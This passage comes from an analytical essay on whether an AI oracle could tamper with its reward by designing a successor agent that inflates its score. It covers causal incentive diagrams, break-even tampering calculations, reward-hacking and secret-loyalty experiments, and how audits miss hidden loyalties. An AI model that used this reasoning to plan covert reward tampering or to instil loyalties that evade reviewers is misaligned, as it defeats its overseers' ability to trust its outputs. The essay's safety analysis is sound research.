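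The length of the chain doesn't affect whether a diagram allows an incentive, because one model that fits the diagram and contains the incentive is enough to show that it does. In one such model, each node copies the one before it. The staff build exactly what the answer describes, the agent does exactly what its design implies, and the scoring arrangements change accordingly. The oracle's choice then carries through to the reward unchanged, however long the chain is.

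### An incentive and an intention

The laboratory's invented scores were 7 for the best honest design and a recorded 10 for a tampering design whose work deserved 5. If the edit is sure to succeed, the oracle's best answer is the tampering design. If the oracle gave that same design but the scoring arrangements were as the honest design would have left them, the reward would be 5 instead of 10. By the definition, the oracle therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the scoring arrangements.

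Suppose instead that the edit succeeds one time in five. The tampering design then has an expected reward of $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 5 = 6$, so the oracle does better to submit the honest design, which earns 7. Even though it answers honestly, the oracle still has an instrumental control incentive under the definition, because honest work scored under the arrangements that the tampering design would have produced has an expected reward of $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 7 = 7.6$. The oracle would benefit from controlling its score if it could do so without making the research worse, but neither design allows that.

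Telling these situations apart requires a definition of intention, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) provides one. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to collect the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. The car's destruction was a side effect, since he would still start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed regardless.

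In the laboratory example with a reliable edit, the false score is intended under this definition, because if the database were certain to read 10 under either design, the honest design would be just as good for the oracle. Suppose the tampering agent also wears out the robotic bench. Even if the bench were certain to wear out under the honest design too, the oracle would still prefer the tampering design, which scores 10 rather than 7, so the damage is a side effect.

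The definition also covers intermediate steps. Ward and colleagues describe a coffee-fetching robot that intends to acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off. The robot would skip any of these steps that was sure to happen without its action. By the same reasoning, an oracle that succeeds in tampering through a successor intends the staff's approval and the successor's intrusion as well as the final number.

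Ward and colleagues proved that the path test for intention is the same as the one for instrumental control incentives, but intention also depends on what the agent believes. In their example, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend that death. Similarly, suppose an oracle's design includes a faulty clean-up routine that happens to leave every database entry at 10. If the oracle did not foresee this, it did not intend the false score. A diagram of the laboratory as it really is would contain the same path whether or not the oracle foresaw the result.

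### What a path leaves open

Everitt and colleagues say that a missing path in a causal diagram can show that an agent lacks an instrumental goal, but a path can never show that it has one, because a variable may be unaffected by another that has an arrow to it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the underlying theorem, which it credits to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If a graph separates two variables, they are independent in every distribution that fits the graph. If it doesn't, they are dependent in at least one such distribution, which need not be the real one. For example, the laboratory's staff might compare every database entry with a signed score sheet and correct any difference, so that the research agent never manages to change anything. A cautious analyst would still draw the arrow from the agent's behaviour to the scoring arrangements.

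A causal diagram can, for example, rule out tampering after the reward is final. If the panel scores the design on first reading and the oracle's episode ends there, nothing the research agent does later can affect the reward. The diagram then has no path to the reward through the agent's behaviour, so the oracle has no incentive to design a tampering successor, however capable the oracle is. There is still a path from the answer to the panel's judgement, so flattery and direct manipulation remain possible.

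Even this conclusion assumes that an agent considers only the effects of its individual decisions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a case with two agents in which each agent's decision affects the other's utility, but no path leads from the first agent's decision to its own utility. The first agent can still affect its own utility, because its general way of deciding can influence how the second agent decides. In the laboratory, this could be a form of bribery. If panel members know that the oracle's designs tend to produce agents that later do favours for generous scorers, they might give high scores on first reading, before any successor exists. The paper leaves open which agents would learn to use this kind of influence.

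A causal diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Agent Incentives* that their results don't help compare the strength of different incentives. A tampering design that works nine times in ten has the same diagram as one that works once in a billion. A longer chain could well make a difference to the probabilities and effort involved at each step, but these have to be estimated by other means.

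Drawing the diagram also requires knowing the causal relationships, and the authors concede that diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. When the staff approve the design, they might correctly leave out any arrow from the research agent to the database because the agent has no database password. If an engineer gives it one in the fourth month, the diagram will no longer be accurate.

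Another difficulty is that a diagram may not show how the parts of a system came to work as they do. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues proposed to stop the post-recommending program from manipulating opinions by rewarding it for *predicted* clicks, which a model computes from an estimate of the user's original opinions. The new diagram has no path through the user's later opinions. Kenton and colleagues object that the model may have learned from past users whose opinions the posts had already influenced. If so, a change in how people react to posts would change the predictions, and through them the program's choices. They conclude that the path test is reliable only if the rule governing each chance or utility node does not depend on the other rules in the system.

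The same problem could arise if a laboratory replaced the six-month score with a model that predicts the panel's eventual score from the design. The research agent would no longer be on any causal path to the reward. But if earlier research agents had inflated some of the scores in the training data, the model would predict high scores for designs like theirs. An oracle that maximised the prediction would propose more such designs, even though the new agent's actions would not affect its reward.

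Finally, an analyst who draws the diamond assumes that the oracle maximises reward. Everitt and colleagues defend this assumption for a system that has stopped learning, arguing that it still acts *as if* it were optimising the reward from its training. Turner objects to exactly this description of trained systems, and redrawing the diagram cannot answer that objection.

### If the successor is a decision-maker too

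In the laboratory's diagram, the research agent's behaviour is a chance event whose probabilities depend on the design. One could instead draw the behaviour as a decision node (a square), with information links from whatever the agent observes, and give the agent its own utility node (a diamond).

Kenton and colleagues offer a criterion for this choice. A system counts as an agent if it would choose its actions differently if they had different effects. If a heater suddenly began to cool the room, its thermostat would go on as before, so the thermostat is not an agent by itself. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this. By the same criterion, a research agent that runs a fixed policy after training would generally be a chance node, and the adaptive system would include the training,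 the engineers and the oracle. A research agent that continues to learn and plan while it works would itself be a decision-maker.

The classification also depends on which variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues show that if a diagram omits a real decision, their procedure labels the variables which that decision directly affects as decisions. An investigator who found the edited database and left the oracle out of the diagram could therefore mistake the choice of what to build for the decision that started the tampering.

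*Agent Incentives* proves its path test for a single decision, so the test does not apply when there are two decision-makers. Kenton and colleagues demonstrate the danger with an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor uses those predictions to choose an action. The critic's utility depends on the accuracy of its predictions.

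Paul Christiano questioned incentive diagrams in 2019 because of this case. In a plausible-looking diagram with the critic as the only agent, no path from the critic's decision to its utility passes through the state of the world or the reward. One would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence either of them, although it clearly is. Kenton and colleagues say that the correct diagram needs two agents and that a useful test would have to capture the agents' joint influence, but they did not have such a test. When they merged the actor and critic into a single agent in a coarser diagram, the expected incentives reappeared.

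Merging the oracle and its successor in the same way would recover the direct-tampering path, but it would assume that the successor pursues the oracle's reward, which is a large part of what we want to find out. An actor and a critic can be merged because their designers built them to work together as parts of one system.

There is a closer precedent in the work on reward tampering. While examining a possible remedy, Everitt and colleagues considered an agent whose reward function can change between one action and the next, and drew its earlier and later selves as separate agents. The diagram contains a path from the earlier agent's action to the later agent's reward function, then through the later agent's action and the resulting state to the *earlier* agent's reward. The earlier agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to influence what the later one optimises. The oracle's version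 of this path is

$$A \to \text{successor's objective} \to C \to \Theta \to R.$$

To tamper through a successor, the oracle must predict how the successor will respond to the objective it is given. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) separates interventions made before agents choose their policies, which the agents can adapt to, from those made afterwards. Writing an objective into the successor's design is the first kind. A hidden routine that edits the database whatever the successor decides is closer to the second. The routine would be easier for the oracle to predict, but probably also easier for a reviewer to find.

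Drawing the successor as a decision-maker also lets us examine its incentives. Once the oracle has answered and the staff have finished building, the successor's choice of policy is a single decision, and the path test applies again. Suppose its utility is the measured performance of electrolytes on its own bench. No path leads from its behaviour through the oracle's score to that utility, so it has no incentive to touch the score. But if the staff renew its computing time only when the panel rates the design highly, a higher score would bring more computing time, which might lead to better electrolytes. The successor would then have its own reason to edit the database, even if the oracle had submitted the design in good faith.

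## What does the longer causal chain change?

A causal diagram can allow for an incentive to tamper no matter how many arrows lie between the oracle's answer and its reward. The oracle may still not act on that incentive, because each extra step can fail and trying to tamper means giving up some of the reward it could have earned by honest work.

Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue for AI systems that explain the world instead of acting in it. They claim that self-preservation plus reward tampering is the best strategy for maximising reward, "if feasible". A plan that depends on reviewers, engineers and a second machine can be more or less feasible.

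### A break-even model

The following model is a small illustration that none of the authors named so far proposed, and all its numbers are invented. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. An honest design earns the oracle $h$ on average. A tampering design earns 1 if the tampering succeeds, which has probability $p$, and $g$ on average if it fails. Tampering pays when

$$p + (1-p)\,g > h, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{h-g}{1-g}.$$

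In the electrolyte laboratory, $p$ is a product of several probabilities. Suppose the reviewers approve the tampering design with probability 0.5. If they do, the tampering feature survives construction with probability 0.6. If it survives, the research agent gains access to the reward process with probability 0.5, and once it has access, it changes the score in time with probability 0.4. Then

$$p = 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.06.$$

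Every factor after the first has to be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. For example, a feature that got past careful reviewers is probably hard to recognise, so the engineers are less likely to notice it than a randomly chosen flaw.

Let $h = 0.7$. If a failed attempt leaves the laboratory with a poor research agent that earns 0.2, the threshold is $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, about ten times the actual probability. The tampering design has an expected reward of about 0.25, so the oracle does much better by submitting the honest one. If the tampering feature hardly affects the research and a failed attempt earns 0.69, the threshold falls to $0.01/0.31$, or about 0.032. The expected reward from tampering is then about 0.709, which exceeds the honest design's reward by less than 0.01.

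The chain is equally long in both cases, which differ only in how much reward the oracle loses if tampering fails. With $p = 0.06$ and $h = 0.7$, tampering raises the oracle's expected reward only if that loss is less than about 0.019. A longer chain can still change the decision when it is close. A second review that half of the tampering designs pass would reduce $p$ to 0.03, and tampering would then no longer raise expected reward even in the case with the smaller loss.

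Suppose an agent that can reach the database directly has a 40% chance of changing its score, but staff will notice a failed attempt and give it 0. Its expected reward from tampering is 0.4, less than the 0.7 it would get for honest work. The oracle is far less likely to succeed, but with $g = 0.69$ it has more reason to try. A longer chain can therefore make tampering more attractive if it sufficiently reduces the reward lost by failing.

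Failed tampering leaves the oracle's average reward almost unchanged only if nobody notices even when the agent tries to change the score and fails. Of all attempts, 50% end at the review, 20% during construction, 15% for lack of access, and 9% because the agent tries to change the score and fails. Suppose reviewers who reject a design ask for another, which gives the oracle a reward of 0.7, and an agent that never tries to change the score gives it 0.69. If staff notice each attempt that fails at the last step and give the oracle 0, its average reward after failure drops to about 0.63. Tampering then has an expected reward of about 0.65 and is not worthwhile.

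The oracle also has some control over these probabilities through the design it chooses. An explicit routine for editing the database might have only a 10% chance of passing review, but a 90% chance of surviving construction and an 80% chance of working once the agent has access. With the same 50% chance of access, it would succeed 3.6% of the time, compared with 6% for the more diffuse feature. An oracle that compares many designs would pick the one it estimates has the highest expected reward.

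Those estimates may be wrong. An oracle that compares thousands of designs will tend to pick one whose chances it has overestimated, because overestimating a design's chances moves it up the ranking. The oracle might therefore attempt tampering that isn't worthwhile, and staff would then see more failed attempts than they would expect from the break-even calculation.

### When there are more questions to come

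An oracle that expects to answer more questions has more reward at stake. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) points out that an agent that took over the world could give itself maximal reward from then on. To get the same reward, an oracle would need only a successor that kept control of the score database.

Suppose 100 further questions follow, and honest answers to them earn 0.7 each. An honest oracle expects $0.7 + 70 = 70.7$ in total. If tampering succeeds, the oracle receives 1 for the design and 1 for every later answer, or 101. If tampering fails and has no effect on the later questions, it receives 0.69 for the design and 70 for the rest. Its expected total is

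$$0.06 \times 101 + 0.94 \times 70.69 \approx 72.5.$$

Tampering now has a larger advantage in expected reward, and the quality of the design hardly matters. Even a tampering design that earns only 0.2 when it fails has an expected total reward of about 72.0. With a single question, such a design needed a 62.5% chance of success to match the expected reward of not tampering, but with 100 questions to follow it needs only about 1.6%.

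But staff who find out about an attempt may stop using the oracle. If failure ends the later questions half the time, the expected total falls to

$$0.06 \times 101 + 0.94 \times (0.69 + 35) \approx 39.6.$$

The oracle would be risking a long series of fairly high rewards for a 6% chance of getting the maximum reward every time. With these numbers, tampering lowers its expected total reward if a failed attempt has more than about a 2.7% chance of ending the later questions. If the attempt had a 30% chance of success, that threshold would rise to about 19%.

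The larger gain depends on the successor keeping control throughout. If it can change only the one score, a successful oracle's total is 71 instead of 101. Its expected total is then 70.709, which beats honesty by the same 0.009 as with a single question. To gain from later questions, the oracle needs its successor to keep running unnoticed until the questions end, which could take decades at six months per question.

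### Means and permission

The break-even model treats each step as a probability, but the indirect route also involves different steps from direct tampering. The comparisons below are also extensions, except where a source is named.

An oracle doesn't need to be able to act itself, because the successor will be able to. If the research agent can use its login to reach the score database, it doesn't matter that the oracle can only produce text. The limits that matter are those on the successor, and its designers will want to give it enough freedom to be useful.

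Against this, the oracle can't adapt its plan once it has answered, as an agent that tampers by its own actions could, and has to rely on the successor to carry it out. (Whether a capable successor would do so for the oracle's benefit is a separate difficulty.)

One commenter on the announcement of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly argued that connecting an oracle to the world in a feedback loop could produce a dangerous agent, but that having it write out a plan is much less worrying. Another commenter thought this plausible but not certain. A third pointed out that people may ask an oracle what code to put into a robot and then install that code. The robot would have its own feedback loop, so a design for an agent is a more worrying plan than, say, a list of experiments for people to perform.

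The indirect route also needs people's permission, whereas a system can edit its own reward without it. This human step is part of the appeal of oracles. The essay *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* suggests that people develop more powerful successor oracles by asking an oracle for advice and making the modifications themselves. It also suggests asking the oracle how to design a safe agent.

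But people can approve designs they shouldn't. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that they remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering, and may become dependent on the oracle. Dependence could weaken the review over time. A panel that has approved ten good designs might read the eleventh less carefully. If a tampering design's chance of passing rose from 50% to 95%, $p$ would rise from 6% to 11.4%. The paper still describes oracles as strictly safer than AI systems that act for themselves.

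Review is also less of a deterrent than the chain of probabilities suggests, because honest designs have to pass it too. If the panel rejects half of all designs, honest or not, and a rejected design earns 0, both strategies lose half their expected reward. Which one earns more then depends only on what happens after approval. Tampering succeeds after approval with probability $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.12$, so this is the figure to compare with the threshold (with $h$ and $g$ also measured after approval). A strict panel deters tampering only to the extent that it rejects tampering designs more often than honest ones.

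The same reasoning applies to any other step that both kinds of design must pass. If laboratories abandon a third of their projects for lack of money, tampering designs fail more often, but the oracle has no more reason to prefer an honest design.

### The score has to stay open

A successor can affect only a reward that is still undecided when it runs. A system with direct access to its reward could tamper within seconds, so it is much less limited by how soon the reward is decided.

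The laboratory waits six months for results, which gives the successor time to tamper with the score. A successor that arrives too late to affect the score for its own design might still affect the scores for later designs.

A very myopic oracle can still benefit from what the research agent does over six months. In Hear This Idea, Cohen describes a very myopic reinforcement learner as one that picks each action to maximise the very next reward. This definition puts no limit on how long that reward takes to arrive. If the oracle answers one question and then receives no reward until the panel has scored the design six months later, the research agent's actions in the meantime can increase the reward the oracle is maximising.

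Another difference is that shutting down the oracle after it has answered does not stop the tampering, because the successor operates without it. Shutting down an agent that tampers by its own actions usually does, unless that agent has already set up a helper elsewhere.

The longer causal chain makes the damage harder to stop, but it doesn't necessarily give the oracle more reason to cause it. An oracle that will receive no reward after a certain date gains no reward from what its successor does after that date. The laboratory could still lose a lot, for example if it trained a replacement oracle on scores that the old research agent was still inflating. Staff can switch off the research agent too, since it runs on their equipment, but they need a reason to suspect it.

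### Who gets the blame

Because the oracle will be asked more questions, it matters a great deal whether staff connect a failed attempt with it. If the oracle wrote to the database itself, the access log would record that. After an indirect attempt, the log records the research agent's login instead. To find the cause, staff would have to consider the oracle's design for the agent, the components the engineers substituted, the retraining after the first version disappointed, and perhaps a fault in the database.

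This works in the oracle's favour, but a longer chain also leaves more records, including the oracle's full answer, the panel's notes, the code history, the training data and the agent's logs. The laboratory could build several copies of the agent to the exact original design and run them on an isolated network with a fake score database. If most of them tried to tamper with the database, the engineers' changes would be an unlikely explanation. But the test would be expensive, and copies that could tell the network was fake might behave differently.

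It is harder to establish that the oracle *chose* the design for its effect on the score, since a bad design can do the same damage by accident. But the laboratory can act without settling this. If staff, as a rule, retired an oracle whenever one of its designs interfered with scoring, regardless of the reason, even moderately good detection would put the oracle's risk of retirement well above the 2.7% at which tampering stopped being worthwhile in the example. The drawback is that the laboratory would also retire some oracles that had made honest mistakes.

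Many failed attempts would still go undetected. In the example, 85% of attempts end before the research agent tries anything. Most of those leave behind a rejected document or a working agent with an odd training objective, and staff would have little reason to investigate either.

### Could training produce such a strategy?

Trial-and-error training can't strengthen behaviour that a system never tries, so an oracle can fail to find a strategy that would earn high reward. Suppose one in 10,000 designs from a partly trained oracle contains a tampering feature, and 6% of those succeed. On average, one success would take about 167,000 designs. At six months per design, a hundred laboratories working in parallel would need more than 800 years.

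An accident in a Google DeepMind experiment illustrates how much the result of training can depend on what a system tries. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to process invented loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it. The researchers think it was already disinclined to do so before this training, which affected what it tried.

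The same experiment shows that training can produce less obvious routes. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to pass on nationality through the tone of its rewrite. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's debt-to-income ratio as very low, but when an English applicant had identical finances, it wrote that the thin margin needed careful consideration. When the researchers changed only the nationality labels, the model's decisions became much worse, which confirmed that it was using nationality.

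In another version, the closest to an oracle with a successor, Farquhar and colleagues trained a model only on the rewriting step. A frozen model, which was no longer being trained, made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision determined the first model's reward. The first model soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality in its decision. The researchers explain that this setup removes a model's incentive to coordinate with its future self but not its incentive to coordinate with the frozen model.

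This is some evidence that a system can learn to earn reward by steering another system through text alone. The laboratory case is much harder because the oracle's successor doesn't exist until after the oracle has answered, and people review and alter the design before it runs. The frozen model existed from the start and always behaved the same way, so the first model could practise on it repeatedly and see the result straight away. The loan model also exploited a forbidden clue without interfering with how its reward was computed, so it did not tamper with the reward process.

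The 800-year estimate is too reassuring for at least two reasons. It assumes that every trial takes six months, but an oracle that designs software agents might receive scores within minutes. It also assumes that tampering either succeeds completely or earns nothing extra. A research agent that describes its results a little too favourably might earn the oracle a slightly higher score, and an agent that leaves out bad results might earn it a higher score still. Training could move in small steps from flattering reports to false ones.

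Training would probably find simpler tricks first. In a follow-up analysis of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning began with a strategy that needed little coordination between the rewrite and the decision, and only later found a better one that did need coordination. An oracle might similarly learn to impress reviewers well before it learned to design an agent that deceives them.

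Planning might produce the strategy even if trial and error doesn't. Another experiment in *MONA* uses a small grid with two blocks and a hole monitored by a camera. The intended task is to push one block into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects this. But an agent that first obstructs the camera's view can push in both blocks and collect the reward twice. Each block earns 1 and each move subtracts 0.01, so a ten-move detour reduces the reward by only a tenth of what the second block adds.

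The researchers computed the agent's behaviour with value iteration, which calculates how good each situation is from the rewards that can follow it. When the agent looked only one step ahead, with a bonus for moves that helped towards the intended result, it pushed in one block. With a longer horizon, it blocked the camera. The agent found this trick by calculation rather than by chance. An oracle with a good enough model of the laboratory could in principle find a tampering design in the same way, but it would have to predict reviewers, engineers and an agent that nobody has built yet, which is far harder than predicting blocks on a grid.

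A long causal chain can include only one step by the oracle. Farquhar and colleagues call reward hacking (obtaining high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want) *multi-step* if at least two of the system's steps were jointly necessary for the total reward but not sufficient individually. They define a step as ending when the system receives a reward or a response from its environment, so an oracle that submits a complete design and then waits takes only one step, however much happens afterwards.

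Learning is easier in one respect for an oracle that gave only one answer, because the reward can only be credited to that answer. An agent that blocks a camera and benefits later must connect the reward with a much earlier move. The delay reduces the oracle's training to a few examples, but it doesn't make each example harder to interpret.

The remaining possibility is that an oracle learns to exploit its scoring on quick tasks, where trial and error works well, and then generalises the habit to a slow one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might still hack its reward over several steps after the training incentive to do so is removed. If developers give the model a "character", it might pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Everitt and colleagues think that acting on a tampering incentive might take advanced causal reasoning, but that there may be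 other ways, since agents often become competent at something before they understand it.

The discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* includes a disagreement about how much training conditions determine whether an agent is dangerous. One commenter thinks a training process is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes, measures them over a long period, keeps the system in a tight feedback loop with the world, and puts more of the world between the system and the outcome. The laboratory's process has all of these features except the tight feedback loop, since the oracle acts once and then waits for months.

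Another commenter replied that knowledge about agents might "jump the gap". For example, a model that has learned to predict deceptive agents might draw an analogy with itself and deceive people too. If so, a slow, resource-intensive training signal would protect much less, because the model would get the relevant ability from elsewhere.

Planning and generalisation both seem more likely sources of tampering than trial and error when scores take months to arrive. If people can build and score a successor in minutes, trial and error becomes a serious possibility.

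### Three routes compared

The table compares the indirect route with two kinds of direct tampering. "Wireheading" here means only that a system sets its own reward signal. The middle column covers other interference by the system's own actions.

| | Wireheading | Other direct tampering | Indirect tampering through a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actions needed** | Writing to the reward signal or its stored value | Altering the reward rule, its inputs or the people who supply feedback | Submitting a design that people will build and run |
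| **Who performs the last step** | The system itself | The system itself, or a person it has misled | The successor, or a person the successor has misled |
| **Timing** | Possibly within seconds of gaining access | From seconds to months, depending on the target | After approval and construction, but before the reward is final |
| **Traces left** | A change to the signal by the system's own process | Altered code, false inputs or unusual contact with scorers | The design, review notes and build history, with the interference itself under the successor's login |
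| **What blocks it** | No write access to the signal | No influence over the rule, its inputs or the scorers | Rejecting the design, keeping the successor away from the scoring process, or settling the reward before it runs |

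## Would the successor serve the oracle's reward once it runs?

Even if staff approve the oracle's design, build it faithfully and give the research agent access to the score database, the agent may not change the score. The break-even model assumed a 40% chance that an agent with access would change it in time. That assumption needs justification, because the agent would do the work and risk a shutdown while the oracle collected the reward.

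Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent whose interests differ from its own and whose knowledge and actions it cannot fully observe. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) recommends this theory for systems in which one AI model hands subtasks to others. The paper distinguishes hidden information, which the agent has about itself before the principal hires it, from hidden action, which the agent takes afterwards. Agency loss is the difference between what the principal wanted and what it gets.

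### A principal that cannot pay

Rauba and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who can't see whether a miner works hard. A good find brings in $2,000 and a bad result $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. The miner shirks on a fixed wage, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A bonus of $100 for a good find gives the miner enough reason to work hard and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

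If the laboratory and the oracle compete for the research agent's loyalty, the laboratory has all the usual tools. It can test the agent before giving it a login, watch what it does, and renew or withdraw its computing time. The oracle can't offer a bonus, and once it has answered, it can't read the agent's logs or dismiss it. It also can't screen the agent in advance, as principals sometimes can, because the agent doesn't exist until people build it.

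Unlike a mine owner, the oracle can influence what the agent wants. Economists mostly take the agent's preferences as given and look for a contract that works around them. An oracle would instead have to design an agent that needs no contract, and economic theory offers little help with that. People face much the same difficulty in giving AI systems the goals they intend. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a passage from the scenario *AI 2027* in which a fictional system called Agent-4 has to solve "its own alignment problem", how to align its successor with itself. Agent-4 can do research on the problem, whereas the laboratory's oracle has to solve it in a single document.

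### Four kinds of successor

A small inequality helps to compare the possibilities. It is an illustration, like the analysis of cases that follows, and none of the works named here contains either. Suppose the research agent could change the panel's 5 to a 10. Let $s$ be the probability that the change succeeds and $r$ the probability that staff notice and switch the agent off. Let $V$ be how much the agent values continuing to run, judged by its other goals, and $w$ the weight it gives to each point of the oracle's reward. Changing the score is worthwhile for the agent when

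$$5sw > rV.$$

With $s = 0.8$, $r = 0.1$ and $V = 20$, the weight has to exceed 0.5. An agent that gives no weight to the oracle's reward won't take even a small risk for it.

The most dependable successor would have the oracle's score as its explicit and only goal. It would have no other goals for a shutdown to thwart, so $V$ would be zero. The oracle would still have to specify the goal carefully, because an agent that wants the panel to honestly think well of the design has a reason to do good research and no reason to edit a database. The oracle needs a successor that cares about the recorded number, so the proximal model from Cohen's example becomes a design requirement.

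A reviewer who can read such a goal can see whose interest it serves. A more ordinary goal, such as "produce results that the panel will rate highly", is harder to judge. Many managers would give a research agent that goal, but because the panel's rating determines the oracle's reward, the agent would pursue that reward even if it had never heard of the oracle. The reviewer should therefore check whether the goal mentions the oracle and whether it depends on the electrolytes or on somebody's opinion of them.

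Alternatively, the successor could do honest research most of the time and favour the oracle only under certain conditions. Researchers have studied models that might favour a person or organisation in this way. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and has not disclosed this. Some secret loyalties are activated in a wider range of situations than others, and the model may either carry out an action fixed in advance or choose one using its own judgement.

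Both ends of this range have drawbacks for an oracle. The oracle would have to predict what the laboratory's database will look like six months later to fix the action in advance. A successor that uses its own judgement could adapt to whatever it finds, but would need a much more general disposition, which is harder to instil. If the design is a program, a reviewer could find a branch that serves no research purpose. If the loyalty comes from training, the reviewer could look for it in the training data or try to trigger it in the finished agent.

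The oracle might instead propose an agent that maximises a reward of its own. Cohen's argument implies that a capable agent of this kind would try to secure its own reward rather than the oracle's, so $w$ would be zero. Whether the oracle benefits depends on how the two rewards are connected. If the panel's score also serves as the agent's reward, an agent that inflates the score raises both rewards. If the agent's reward comes from instrument readings, it might forge the readings and impress the panel without aiming to. But the agent could also write the maximum into its own memory and stop working. The panel would then have nothing to read after six months, and the oracle might get a 1 instead of the 7 it could have had for an honest design.

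To make a reward maximiser useful, the oracle has to tie the agent's reward to its own. A reviewer can look for this by tracing where each reward comes from, without having to find out anything about the agent's motives. (Cohen and colleagues simply assume this willingness in the helper from their robot example.)

Finally, the agent may have a different goal, such as finding better electrolytes. It would lose nothing by ignoring a bargain to look after the oracle's score in return for a generous computing budget, because it has the budget from the day it starts running and the oracle can't take it back. An oracle could try to design an agent that honours such bargains anyway, but that would be another way of building in loyalty.

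The agent could still have reasons of its own to help, such as computing time that depends on the panel's rating. It might also expect to deal with the oracle again. Suppose the laboratory asks the oracle every year how to upgrade the agent. The agent then gains from keeping the oracle in use, and the oracle can tell from a 10 where it expected a 5 that the agent has done its part. A reviewer can find both arrangements in the laboratory's own procedures. (Whether several oracles could strike a similar bargain with one another is a separate question.)

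### Writing a goal and training one

How much a reviewer can learn about the successor's goal depends on the kind of design the oracle provides. If the oracle writes a planning program with the successor's goal stated in code, the program will pursue that goal, and anyone who can read the code can see it. Most capable AI agents, however, come from training. A design for one would specify a starting model, training data, a reward function and a schedule, but it wouldn't state what goal the trained agent will have.

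This uncertainty affects the oracle as well as the reviewers. If Turner is right that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce systems that want reward, an oracle that recommends training the research agent on the panel's scores can't count on the agent caring about scores rather than, say, chemistry.

The successor's loyalty would also have to survive any training the laboratory does afterwards. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* makes the same point about secret loyalties instilled by a human attacker. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, cite earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger) did persist through safety training. But Hubinger and colleagues could test and revise the behaviours and training method they chose, while the oracle would have to predict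 what engineers will later do to its agent.

Objectives seem harder to pass on than capabilities. In *RSI Control*, Zhou and Sehwag (2026) instructed AI agents to install an unrequested property in a small model the agents were training. The agents succeeded in 45% of runs when the property was a capability, but in only 20% when it was an objective.

### An experiment on secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger trained secret loyalties into versions of the language model Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each model was meant to encourage users to act on their extreme views if doing so would benefit a particular politician, and to behave normally in all other conversations. The training set contained about 60,000 artificial conversations, including many in which the model should refuse because the views or the politician were different.

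In new conversations that met the condition, models of every size showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations when the user's views didn't meet the condition, and in at most 1% when the politician was different. For comparison, the medium-sized model learned to answer one fixed phrase with another every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. This suggests that a general loyalty takes far more training than a fixed reaction and is still less reliable.

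The researchers then audited the models by questioning them in several ways, without examining their internals, and varied how much the auditor knew. The auditor detected nothing when told only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when also told which condition activates it. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and the model.

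An auditor of the laboratory's research agent would start with the more useful piece of information, a likely beneficiary, because the oracle that designed the agent is an obvious suspect. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* says that a secret loyalty's specific beneficiary gives defenders a place to start looking. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* suggests examining a model's internals for signs that one entity has a special role in guiding its actions, though a narrow loyalty may leave fewer signs. Even so, a detection rate of 17% at best is low. An agent that only wants its project to look successful would be even harder to catch this way, because it has no special attitude toward the oracle.

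The loyalty was easier to detect in the training data than in the finished model. A second AI model rated how concerning each conversation was in a sample of 100 from the training data. When one conversation in eight came from the loyalty set, so did five of the seven with the highest rating. When the proportion was one in 32, one of the three with the highest rating came from that set. A training set supplied with the oracle's design is therefore worth examining, although Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated methods might evade such checks.

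The experiment shows that training can produce a narrow loyalty that questioning rarely reveals, but not that an oracle could produce one. People chose the beneficiary, wrote the specification and measured the result, and they tested the models only in conversation. The loyalty also carried over poorly to unfamiliar situations. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the condition, it elicited the behaviour from the three main models in 40% to 50% of conversations, but in at most 3% from models trained on a smaller share of loyalty examples. The higher figures are hard to interpret because the smallest model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of these audits before any loyalty training. An oracle would need its successor to recognise the right moment in a laboratory whose details could only be guessed at when the training data was made.

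### Traits that pass through unrelated data

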